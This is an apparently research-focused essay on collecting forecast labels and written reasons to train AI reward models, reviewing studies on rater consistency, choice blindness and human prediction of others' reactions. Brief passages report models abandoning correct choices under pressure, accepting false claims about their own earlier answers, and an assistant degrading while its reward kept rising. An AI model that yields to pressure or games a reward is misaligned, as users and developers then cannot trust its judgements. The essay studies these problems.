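Medical researchers have used categories to forecast harm from AI answers. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), clinicians rated the severity and likelihood of harm from answers to 140 medical questions. They thought 29.7% of answers from Google's Flan-PaLM could lead to harm, compared with 5.9% from a version adapted to medicine and 5.7% from other clinicians. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* uses the same two ratings to compare models with clinicians in Kenya. Rating severity and likelihood separately distinguishes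 a small chance of death from a large chance of a headache. But only one clinician rated each answer in the Flan-PaLM evaluation, so we can't tell from the results how often clinicians would disagree.

"Likely" may mean 55% to one rater and 90% to another, and what happens later won't prove either wrong. A numerical probability is easier to test. If the forecasts are accurate, about 40% of the users given a 40% chance of calling will call.

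A single number can make a rater seem to know more than they do, and some raters will enter 50% when they mean "no idea". Many answers at exactly 50% are a sign of this. Asking for a range could help. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), raters judged how confident an AI's wording sounded by setting two sliders, one for the lowest likely chance and one for the highest. With the same sliders, a forecaster who knows little about a user could answer 10 to 70%, and one with better evidence could answer 35 to 45%. Both ranges centre on 40%, but the developer can see from their widths which forecast is firmer.

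### Whether raters have an answer to give

These choices assume that raters have a view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people who rate AI responses often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they hold no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Many give an unrelated answer when asked again months later. Other people have relevant concerns but form a judgement on the spot, which varies with what the wording brings to mind. If training treats all of these answers as preferences, the reward model learns partly from arbitrary answers and the effects of question wording.

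Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of them. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version of the same request 0.

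The errors do not simply cancel out, because people who rated less consistently also saw less harm on average. Removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Most repeated ratings were fairly close. For PluriHarms requests with the same meaning, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other.

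Part of this criticism doesn't apply to forecast questions. If a rater has no preference between A and B, a preference label has nothing to measure, but a forecast about the call will still turn out right or wrong. A rater who knows nothing special about this user can still make a sensible forecast from how often people in such quarrels make contact, though that forecast will be the same for A and B.

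The way a rater arrives at the answer can be just as unstable. Someone may give 30% today and 60% next week, or answer differently when the question uses "reach out" instead of "contact". The developer should therefore repeat some questions later and in different words, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for preferences. A rater can still be consistently wrong, but the developer can also check a forecast against what happened. This check is less reliable for feelings, because the developer has to ask the user whether they felt relieved, and the user may make up an answer on the spot too.

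Raters who cannot make a forecast need a way to say so. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, adding "I don't know" to a survey can change the distribution of answers dramatically. This option has to be separate from "no effect", which is itself a prediction. In STOU, for example, a model answers "none" when it thinks a request is harmless. Some raters will choose "cannot predict" to save effort, but they will save less if they have to give a reason.

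### The form for the sister example

Suppose the user in the sister example adds that the two have not spoken for four days. Two raters read the message, and each sees one response. Every question includes the answer "cannot predict", followed by a box where the rater can say what information is missing.

| Question | Rater who sees response A | Rater who sees response B |
|---|---|---|
| Before you read the response: how likely is this user to contact their sister within 7 days? (lowest and highest chance) | 20–40% | 25–45% |
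| How will the user feel just after reading the response? (worse / no change / slightly better / much better) | Much better | Slightly better |
| How sure will the user then be of having been in the right? (less / no change / more) | More | Less |
| How likely is the user now to contact their sister within 7 days? (lowest and highest chance) | 15–35% | 35–55% |
| What is the user most likely to do about the quarrel in that time? (own words) | Wait for her to apologise | Send her a short message |
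| If the user does contact her, how likely is she to agree to talk? (lowest and highest chance) | Cannot predict: nothing about how she handled earlier quarrels | Cannot predict: only the user's side of the story |
| Could the response seriously harm a more vulnerable user or someone else? (who, how and with what result, or "no") | A user with no other family; breaks off contact; loses their main support | A user with an abusive sister; gets back in touch; suffers more abuse |

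The first question gives the developer each rater's forecast before reading the response. Using the middle of each range, the forecast chance of contact after reading is 25% for A and 45% for B, a gap of 20 percentage points. But the rater who saw B started at 35%, while the rater who saw A started at 30%. Response A lowered the first rater's forecast by 5 points and response B raised the second rater's by 10, so the changes differ by 15 points. With only two raters, this difference could still reflect how they use the scale, so the developer would want several raters for each response.

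The last question is about a different person from the others, so its answers should stay out of the forecast for this user. They show that response B, which looks better for contact with the sister, would be the more dangerous response for someone whose sister is abusive. The assistant could ask the user about abuse before suggesting a call.

Neither rater could predict how the sister would respond. Entering 50% or "no effect" for them would invent a forecast they didn't make. The developer should leave the label blank and count how often this happens, because dropping all such conversations would leave mostly the easier quarrels for training. If most raters choose "cannot predict" here, adding raters won't help, and the developer will have to ask users who contacted their sisters how the sisters responded.

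## Asking raters for written reasons

In the form for the sister example, the rater who read response A put the chance of contact at 15 to 35%. The range does not show why. The rater may have thought that the user would feel supported and see no need to call, or that four days of silence already made a call unlikely. A developer can ask raters to write down their reasons, which several datasets already include for quality labels.

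Asking for written reasons can produce three kinds of text. In a *justification*, the rater defends a judgement of the response: "A is better because it is warm and answers the question." In a *causal forecast*, the rater predicts how the response will affect the user: "The user will feel backed, so they will not call." A *reported reaction* comes from the user: "I felt relieved, but it never asked what she had said." These are easy to confuse because "this is comforting" could be a rater's opinion, a prediction about the user or the user's own experience.

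| | Justification | Causal forecast | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Rater | Rater | User |
| Subject | Merits of the response | A later effect and its cause | What the user felt or thought on reading |
| What can prove it wrong | The text of the response | What the user later feels and does | Very little, since only the user knows |
| Label it belongs with | Quality | Forecast | Outcome, with a horizon of seconds |

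### Reasons that a reward model writes first

The reward models described so far return only a number. A generative reward model writes an assessment of both responses before choosing the better one, so raters' written reasons seem like ideal training text for it.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA had raters explain each choice they made between two responses. The team trained one copy of the model Llama-3.1-70B to write a justification followed by a verdict, and another to give only the verdict. They then tested both copies on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of responses in which the better one is known.

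| Model trained to give | Overall accuracy (%) | Hard chat comparisons (%) | Maths and code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| A single score (best version) | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

Learning to write the justifications lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points. The team suspects that a model works out why one response is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. But most of the loss came from maths and code. On hard chat comparisons, which are closest to what the raters had judged, the justifications raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The training set was also small, at about 6,600 tasks, and raters had written their reasons in free form. The single-score model was the most accurate, though it had also learned from separate helpfulness ratings. It also used far less computation, since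 a written assessment can take hundreds of times as much as a score.

Later work mostly uses raters' reasons to check a reward model's own reasons, instead of requiring the model to copy them. A model choosing between two verdicts can easily pick the right response for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flawed reasons behind 20 to 30% of correct verdicts, even from leading models.

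*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants adverts of at most 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, both chose the response that raters preferred. In its explanation, o3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised the preferred response's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

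To train a reward model to avoid this, the team first used GPT-5 to split each rater's justification into separate points, such as "A exceeds 100 characters". The reward model lists its own points and gives a verdict, and another model matches its points to the rater's, one to one. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where the verdict scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The score for reasons runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the model's list covers all the rater's points and puts them first. A right verdict with reasons worth 0.5 therefore earns 0.5, and a right verdict with no matching reason earns nothing. The team also tried rewarding reasons alone, but the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

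The combined reward worked better than rewarding verdicts alone. Average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for one model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. An assistant trained against the larger model scored 69% on a creative writing test, compared with 62% for one trained against the verdict-only version. Training on verdicts alone also made the reasons worse. It raised the share of points that praised one response without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%, while the combined reward cut that share to almost zero.

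Poor reasons may do damage later, when the reward model is used to train an assistant. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that agreed with raters about equally often, at 74.7% and 74.1%. The first gave reasons that did not match a reference for 59% of its correct verdicts, and the second did so for 40%. An assistant trained against the first model got worse on general tests while its reward kept rising, and one trained against the second improved. Two models are too few to show that the reasons caused the difference. The mismatch rates may also be biased, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, or merged them from raters' comments, and then judged the matches. It had the lowest mismatch rate of any model tested, as one would expect if it favoured its own style of reasoning.

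Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging the Justification* that matching a reference has another weakness, because a valid reason may be missing from the reference and a poor one may resemble it. Without using a reference, their method scores whether the evidence supports the stated claims, whether the claims cover the important differences, and whether together they justify the verdict. It then multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so one low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63. One small model trained this way averaged 64.1% accuracy across two benchmarks, compared with 60.9% after verdict-only training.

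A reason can also change the label without becoming training text. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) builds people's safety reasons into the preference labels that train an agent's reward model.

### What users were thinking

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected reasons and reactions from users themselves. They asked 1,058 people to do two everyday tasks of their own choosing with a chatbot, with ten minutes for each. Participants could note why they had sent a message and how they reacted to each response. The chatbot was one of 20 models and did not receive the notes. The team gathered 10,174 notes, which it calls thoughts, from 2,155 conversations.

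About 72% of the reactions were clearly positive. Most of the others were complaints about the response's content, style, length, or breadth. Users often kept their reactions to themselves. When a language model scored how much of a reaction was expressed in the user's next message, the average was 2.0 on a scale from 1 (none of it) to 5 (all of it).

Frontier models were poor at inferring users' thoughts from the conversation. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.93 out of 5 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, where 2 means a minimal match and 3 a partial one. The models scored lower on reactions even though, for those, they could read the user's next message if there was one. In one case, a user asked for a quick meal before the gym, got a recipe, and replied that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was partly dissatisfied, but the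 user's note began, "Wow. Very detailed and organized". A human rater could easily make the same mistake, although the test did not include human raters. Newer models may do better.

Jin and colleagues report that thoughts improved the prediction of users' next messages by 41.7% in relative terms. The similarity between predicted and actual messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 on a 100-point scale, where 25 means minimal overlap and 50 a partial match, so the typical prediction was still poor. The test used only thoughts that a model had rated as informative. Participants could also add notes at any time, so some may have written down a reaction after sending the message that the models had to predict.

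The team also used the thoughts to guide rewriting. When a note expressed dissatisfaction, GPT-5.4 used the note, the conversation and the original response to write an improved one. The team then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on pairs of original and improved responses to favour the improved one. For comparison, the team also made rewrites guided only by the user's next message. It tested the results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates below are adjusted for style.

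| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Pairs | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None of these rewrites | – | 22.5 |
| Rewrites guided by messages in WildChat, an older dataset | 1,000 | 41.5 |
| Rewrites guided by messages in ThoughtTrace | 450 | 43.6 |
| Rewrites guided by thoughts in ThoughtTrace | 1,000 | 48.1 |

The gain of 25.6 percentage points is measured against the model without this training. Ordinary messages from the same conversations gave 21.1 of those points, and thoughts added 4.5. The thoughts also supplied more than twice as many training pairs, because they revealed complaints that users never sent. That is an advantage of collecting thoughts, but the comparison doesn't show whether a thought is a better guide than a message when both are available. GPT-5.4 wrote all the rewrites, so some of each gain may come from imitating a stronger model. Arena-Hard also doesn't measure whether the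 dissatisfied users would have liked the new responses.

A rater's prediction of how a response will affect the user could guide rewriting in the same way. If the rater predicts that response A will leave the user feeling supported but unlikely to call, the rewriter can keep the sympathy and add a suggestion to call. The rewriter would learn much less from a justification such as "A is warm".

Jin and colleagues warn that taking notes can change the conversation because people may adopt clearer or more extreme views, which are easier to write down. They also propose training user simulators on these written thoughts, which would carry any such distortion into the simulated users.

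### Reasons for choices that people did not make

If a developer uses a reason to explain or check a label, the reason should be related to how the rater chose. Psychologists have long doubted that people can report this. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by citing differences that did not exist.

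*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with AI feedback. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the next page labeled the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval 86 to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected.

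This does not mean that participants invented 91% of their reasons. Wu traced the content of each one:

| Content of the justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 9% |
| Draws on the swapped response | 21% |
| Draws on the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the swapped-in response, and a third still fitted the original choice. The swaps were hard to spot because the page showed a single response with no A or B label. Many participants may have had no firm preference, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The experiment shows that a rater can write a fluent reason for a label they never gave, but it does not show that 91% of labels are wrong, because ordinary labelling platforms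 do not swap responses.

Raters' reasons may be useful even if they did not cause the choice. For example, "This advert is over 100 characters" is true or false regardless of why the rater preferred the other advert. This may be why concrete points improve reward models even when raters thought of some of them only after choosing.

Models acting as raters have a related problem. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim when their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. Without those reasons, some did far worse. DeepSeek-R1, for example, accepted the claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu instead urged models to reconsider a choice, they usually changed it. The median rate was 91% across the 13 models that had a clean test. A model's second answer under pressure is therefore weak evidence about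 its first.

### Catching careless labels

Developers have good reason to look for bad labels, because these barely change the results of ordinary accuracy tests. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for the better and worse responses.

Written reasons may help by making raters more careful, a benefit that *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* attributes to earlier annotation work. They also allow a simple check, in which someone sees the reason and both responses, but not the label, and tries to tell which response the rater chose. *RationalRewards* (2026) applies a similar test to reasons that a model wrote for image preferences, and about 72% passed. The test would catch "Good response. I like it", but not a detailed reason made up to fit the label.

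A record of how a rater read the responses is harder to make up afterwards than a written reason. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that 300 raters had to move the mouse over it to read. Three raters judged each of 1,000 pairs, and two raters of the same pair agreed 59% of the time. Raters reread something in 54% of cases, and did so more often when they agreed with each other. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

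Slow reading and hesitation therefore seem to be signs of a hard comparison, so filtering out labels that show them would leave mostly easy pairs. It makes more sense to remove labels from raters who read almost nothing. De Langis and colleagues dropped the 1.9% of cases in which the rater had uncovered less than a tenth of the words. In the remaining cases, the share of the text that raters uncovered made no clear difference to agreement.

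Raters most often skipped the ends of responses, especially of the one they rejected. This could affect forecasts more than quality ratings. If response B suggests the call only in its last sentence, a rater who stops halfway will predict its effect as if it made no such suggestion. A developer can catch this without mouse tracking by asking raters what the response advises the user to do.

### Reasons that the outcome can contradict

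Choice blindness affects what people report about their own choices, but if a rater's reason is a causal forecast, a developer can check it against what happens to the user. For example, "The user will feel backed, so they will not call" predicts a feeling and an action. A developer can't check "A is better because it is warm" in the same way, because it doesn't predict what will happen to the user.

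The causal claim in "so" is harder to check, because the user might feel backed but not call for some other reason, such as a busy week. One user can't settle this, but comparing responses can help. Suppose two raters both put the chance of a call after response A at 25%. One thinks the user will feel backed and see no need to call. The other thinks the user won't call because A never suggests it.

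Both raters forecast 25%, but their reasons lead to different forecasts for response C, which takes the user's side and also suggests a call. The first rater should expect about 25% again, and the second perhaps 45%. The developer can randomly assign several hundred users to A or C. If 26% call after A and 44% after C, the second rater's explanation fits better. The developer has then learned that the assistant can sympathise without discouraging people from calling, which the two forecasts of 25% could not have shown.

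Part of a causal forecast can be checked before anyone follows up with the user. Anyone can see from A's text whether it suggests a call, so the kind of evidence check that Sun and colleagues use would work for that step, but not for "the user will feel backed", which only the user can confirm.

Raters can still pick a number first and then invent a causal story to fit it. The form could ask for the story before the number. Wu similarly suggests that raters state their criteria before choosing, but did not test that order. The reward models described above all learned from judgements of quality, so we also don't know whether causal forecasts would make better training text.

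### The time a reason takes

Raters spend much of their labeling time reading. In the mouse-tracking study, the two responses together averaged 272 words and took roughly a minute and a half to read, at about a third of a second per word. Using the mouse slowed raters down, so ordinary reading should be somewhat faster. Raters earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs of responses.

Typing a 30-word reason at 40 words a minute adds 45 seconds to each label, not counting time to think. If a label without a reason takes 90 seconds, 100 hours of work will produce 4,000 labels, but only about 2,700 if each needs a reason. Users can write shorter reasons than raters because they don't have to work out a stranger's situation. In ThoughtTrace, most notes were 4 to 20 tokens long, at most about a sentence, and each person wrote about ten across two tasks.

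Developers can also collect reasons for only some of the labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a second model that learns from the comparisons with human reasons and then scores the reward model's reasons on the rest. The team reports results comparable to having human reasons for every comparison. For forecasts, asking for a reason on a random fifth of the labels would still yield about 3,600 labels from the same 100 hours. Because the choice is random, the developer can also compare forecasts made with and without a reason to see whether writing one changes the forecast.

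## How well people predict other people's reactions

Forecast labels are worth paying for only if raters can predict users' reactions fairly well. A rater can give a sensible reason why the user will call their sister, and the user may still not call. Few researchers have tested how well people predict reactions to AI responses, and those who have mostly looked at reactions within minutes. The rest of the evidence comes from psychologists and political scientists, who asked people to predict feelings, choices or social reactions and then recorded what happened. People are much better at some of these predictions than others.

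### Errors of level and errors of ranking

A forecast has a level error if the predicted amount is too high or too low. A pair of forecasts has a ranking error if it puts two responses in the wrong order. Suppose that 30% of users contact their sister after response A and 42% after response B, and that two raters make these forecasts without knowing the result:

| | Contact after A | Contact after B | Average error | Higher response |
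|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 30% | 42% | – | B |
| First rater | 50% | 62% | 20 points | B |
| Second rater | 38% | 34% | 8 points | A |

The second rater's forecasts are closer to the truth on average, but training on them would push the assistant towards the wrong response. The first rater's forecasts are 20 points too high for both responses, so the difference between them is still right. Since a reward model learns only from differences between responses, an error shared by both forecasts cancels out.

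Level errors matter when they affect one response more than the other. If the first rater had overestimated only A, the forecasts would have been 50% and 42%, and A would have ranked first. Level errors also matter when a developer adds up several effects. If raters double every effect on mood but judge effects on behaviour correctly, tonight's relief will count twice as much as it should relative to next week's call.

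To rank responses well, raters also have to predict how different responses would affect the same user. Some raters may be able to tell which users are likely to call their sisters whichever response they get, but this doesn't help them choose between A and B for a given user.

### Feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of future feelings an affective forecast. The best-known error is the impact bias, which is overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect someone's feelings. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes two causes. People imagine the central part of an event, such as a sunset on a beach holiday, and forget the sunburn and the wet sand. They also underestimate how quickly they will get used to things. A rater who has just read an AI's response may make both mistakes by imagining the user's relief and forgetting that the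 user has work in the morning and that the relief will fade.

Much of the early research concerned rare events such as elections. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary days. For a week, 209 adults in Australia rated their feelings on 100-point scales up to nine times a day. Each evening, they also predicted how they would feel the next day. They overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6, compared with the ratings they gave during that next day. When they predicted the whole week, they overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points.

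People also predicted their usual mood well, but they predicted which days would be better or worse much less well. Calculated from the spreads that Moeck and colleagues report, the correlation between people's average forecasts and their average end-of-day ratings is about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across one person's days, the correlation is only about 0.3 for positive feelings and 0.25 for negative ones. Choosing between two responses for one user is more like predicting which days will be better, and a rater knows far less about the user than these people knew about themselves.

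People predicted their feelings about a specific event more accurately. In a second study, 69 Stanford students and alumni named the event they were least looking forward to each morning for two weeks, predicted how it would make them feel, and reported in the evening how it had. On a five-point scale, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15. Across one person's events, predicted and reported feelings had a correlation of about 0.5. The two studies differed in other ways, including how far ahead people were predicting, but the results suggest it is better to ask how the user will feel about the quarrel than what kind of day they will have.

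Accuracy also depends on which feature of a feeling people predict. Carlson and colleagues followed 178 medical students who were about to learn which hospital programme would train them. The students predicted how happy they would feel one evening in the following week, and reported their actual happiness that week. Their forecasts of how intensely happy they would be were off by an average of 0.89 points on a nine-point scale. The average error was 1.12 points for how often they would feel happy and 1.62 for how much of the day they would spend in a happy mood, although the last figure may be higher partly because it used an 11-point scale. On average, the students overestimated how often and how long they would be happy, but not how intensely.

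They also made larger errors when they got a programme they had ranked lower. A rater may therefore predict the user's feelings less accurately if the user's call to their sister goes badly than if it goes well, though nobody has tested this for such calls.

In a 2009 paper on what they called empathic forecasting, Pollmann and Finkenauer reported that people show the impact bias, overestimating how strongly events affect feelings, when they predict other people's feelings as well as their own. Raters who exaggerate the effects of two AI responses may still rank them correctly. But if one response is more emotional, raters may exaggerate its effect more, which could change the ranking.

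People know a good deal about how one feeling leads to another. Thornton and Tamir (2017), in *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions*, used three datasets of people's repeated reports of their emotions to calculate how often each emotion followed another. Other participants then estimated how likely these changes were, and their estimates matched the real rates closely. Knowing which emotions resemble each other could not fully explain this accuracy.

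A rater can use this knowledge to judge whether an angry user is more likely to feel calm or guilty next. But the participants estimated what usually follows anger across many people, which is the same whichever response the user reads. To rank responses A and B, the rater also has to know how each would change what the user feels next.

The usual course of emotions is less informative for predictions further ahead. In *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) asked 62 people to rate the likelihood of every change among 37 emotions, at five intervals from 15 minutes to four days. The ratings became more uncertain as the interval grew. That uncertainty is reasonable, but it means raters may not be able to predict much about which response will leave the user happier several days later.

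### Choices

People can predict the broad pattern of other people's choices while getting the percentages wrong. In *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave 138 undergraduates 90 choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount of money. Half the students chose for themselves and half predicted another student's choices. Each gamble paid the same on average as the guaranteed amount, so the choice showed how much risk the student wanted to take.

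| Gamble | Students who took it | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Large chance of a loss | 66% | 58% |
| Small chance of a win | 58% | 47% |
| Large chance of a win | 31% | 39% |
| Small chance of a loss | 23% | 32% |

The predictions are in the same order as the choices, but each is closer to 50%. The researchers traced most of the difference to emotion. Predictors knew which feelings would drive the choice but underestimated their strength. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, students gave 0.58 for how elated they would be to win an unlikely prize, while predictors expected 0.45. This is the opposite of the impact bias, so a developer can't correct raters' forecasts by assuming raters always exaggerate feelings.

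A reward model trained on the predicted percentages would learn the right order but understate the differences. Training on yes-or-no predictions would be riskier. Most students took the gamble when the chance of winning was small, but a predictor who expected 47% to take it would answer "no". This is another reason to ask raters for probabilities.

The four kinds of gamble were easy to rank because they produced very different choices. Predicting the effects of political messages is harder, and more like choosing between two plausible pieces of advice. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested 172 real campaign messages on 21 issues, including the legalisation of marijuana and the cancellation of student debt. They randomly assigned more than 23,000 people to read messages or to read none, then compared the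 groups' opinions on the issues to estimate each message's effect.

The team then had 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public predict the messages' effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the public also expected the messages to change more minds than they did. After Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this overestimate, the professionals were not meaningfully better than the public at telling which messages worked. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the professionals said they were directly involved in developing messages, and neither experience nor knowledge of the issue made them more accurate.

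This is the most discouraging result for forecast labels, because the sample is very large and the task was to rank short texts by their effect on readers. That task may still be harder than the sister example. Messages that argue for the same policy may differ little in their effects, and someone who reads one paragraph about student debt has little reason to change their mind. Response B suggests a specific action and response A doesn't, so their effects on whether the user calls may be easier to tell apart. A developer who asks raters to rank two versions of B that differ only in tone should expect results more like those for the campaign messages.

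Forecasters did somewhat better with messages encouraging people to wear masks. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and members of the public predicted the effects of seven messages on Democrats and Republicans. Their predictions correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects. They also expected the messages to work better on Democrats than on Republicans, but Democrats hardly responded.

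People are sometimes wrong about whether a text will help or do harm. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked Americans how real news articles would affect people who doubt climate change. Supporters of climate action expected no effect, and doubters expected the articles to strengthen their doubts. In the experiment, the articles made doubters more concerned, though the effects on their willingness to change their behaviour or support climate policies were mixed. Raters who shared the doubters' expectation would score the articles lower than no article at all.

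Asking whether a text is persuasive can also produce a quality label by accident. During the COVID-19 pandemic, participants in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* rated the persuasiveness of many short messages, and several scored clearly higher than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on other people, showing each person one message. All four raised intentions to follow health advice compared with no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* similarly cites earlier research that found people tend to like persuasive messages, but making a message more likeable doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. The forecast question should therefore ask what the user will do, as the form for the sister example does.

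### How the other person will react

People err more consistently when they predict how others will treat them, expecting harsher reactions than they get. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) studied Democrats and Republicans who imagined or expressed disagreement with their own party. In the first main study, half of the 500 participants imagined changing their own mind about abortion, immigration or guns and predicted how a fellow party member would react. The other half said how they would react to someone who had changed their mind.

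Across ten studies with 4,535 people, some of which involved live conversations, participants expected more rejection than others showed, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical predictor expected more rejection than about 81% of people reported. Spelman and colleagues think people worry too much about seeming disloyal. Participants predicted more accurately after briefly reflecting on their past loyalty to the party, but they still expected too much rejection.

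People also tend to underestimate how well others will respond to friendly acts. In 2018, Kumar and Epley reported that people who wrote letters of gratitude underestimated how pleased and overestimated how awkward the recipients would feel. Other experiments have found that people underestimate how interested strangers are in a serious conversation.

The user in the sister example may be putting off the call because of the same pessimism, and a rater who reads only the user's account could easily adopt it. Suppose 30% of users call after response A and 42% after response B, and six in ten calls go well. The chance of a good conversation is then 18% after A and 25% after B. If the rater expects only three in ten calls to go well, the forecasts fall to 9% and 13%. B is still ahead, but by under 4 points instead of about 7, so A could rate higher overall once the developer adds in the user's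 relief tonight.

How far these findings apply to raters is uncertain. The participants in the political studies were mostly strangers, while sisters share a long history. People were also predicting how others would treat them, whereas a rater has no reason to fear rejection by a user's sister. Some users have good reason to expect a hostile reply, so making every such forecast more optimistic would be dangerous for a user whose sister is abusive.

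### Reactions to an AI's response

The closest test of raters' task so far is *UXBench* (2026), by Hong, Zeng and colleagues. It contains 2,000 responses from a Chinese AI assistant. Users gave half of them positive feedback and half negative. A judge reads the conversation and predicts which kind the response received, so guessing would score 50%. The team tested 26 models, trained another on feedback from later conversations, and asked three people with at least three years' experience in customer service call centres to judge 50 cases each.

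| Judge | All cases (%) | Positive feedback (%) | Negative feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the best untrained model | 75.3 | 89.1 | 61.5 |
| Model trained on user feedback | 77.2 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Three human experts | 66, 68 and 74 | about 56 to 76 | 72 to 76 |

The range for positive feedback in the last row follows from the other two columns. Together, the experts were right about 69% of the time. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 62 to 77%, so the test can't show that the best model beats people. But models and people seem to make different mistakes. All the untrained models predicted positive feedback too often, and one of them, DeepSeek V3, identified only 12% of the responses that users disliked. The experts identified most of the disliked responses but also expected complaints about many that users had liked.

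Adding a third answer, "neutral", made the models less accurate, because many of them used it for difficult negative cases. A developer who gives models the form from the sister example should therefore check whether they use "no effect" the same way.

These scores may be higher than raters would achieve in ordinary use, because other AI models had helped select cases in which the feedback seemed credible and representative. The researchers also counted only 65 dislikes in a sample of about 40,000 conversations, so the people who click the dislike button may be unusual. Above all, the users were themselves labeling quality. A predicted dislike is easier to check than a predicted call next week, but we learn little from it about what happens after the user closes the app. Newer models may also do better than those tested.

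Outside raters were worse at predicting users' ratings of an assistant for cooking and home repairs. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) chose 100 conversations that users had rated from 1 to 5, with 20 at each rating. Three people read the transcripts and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the users' ratings (0.24), although the raters agreed well with one another (0.70).

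When the researchers reduced the ratings to positive (3 to 5) or negative (1 or 2), the raters matched the users 61% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who called every conversation positive. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the poor match to the raters' stricter standards, because the raters gave an average of 2.7 and the users 3.4. But the sample had 20 conversations at each rating, so the users' average in it must be 3.0, and the raters' average was probably only about 0.3 points lower. The 3.4 figure is close to the average for all 5,000 or so rated conversations. The low correlation also means that the raters put many conversations in the wrong order, which strictness alone would not cause. Users knew things that the transcripts left out, such as whether a recipe worked.

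Users themselves can misjudge how a conversation will affect them. In one experiment for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people predicted how lonely they would feel after 15 minutes of an activity, then did it. The scores below combine loneliness and lack of connection on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Activity | Expected loneliness | Actual loneliness |
|---|---|---|
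| Talking to a person | 36 | 33 |
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 44 | 34 |
| Watching YouTube | 45 | 37 |
| Doing nothing | 61 | 64 |

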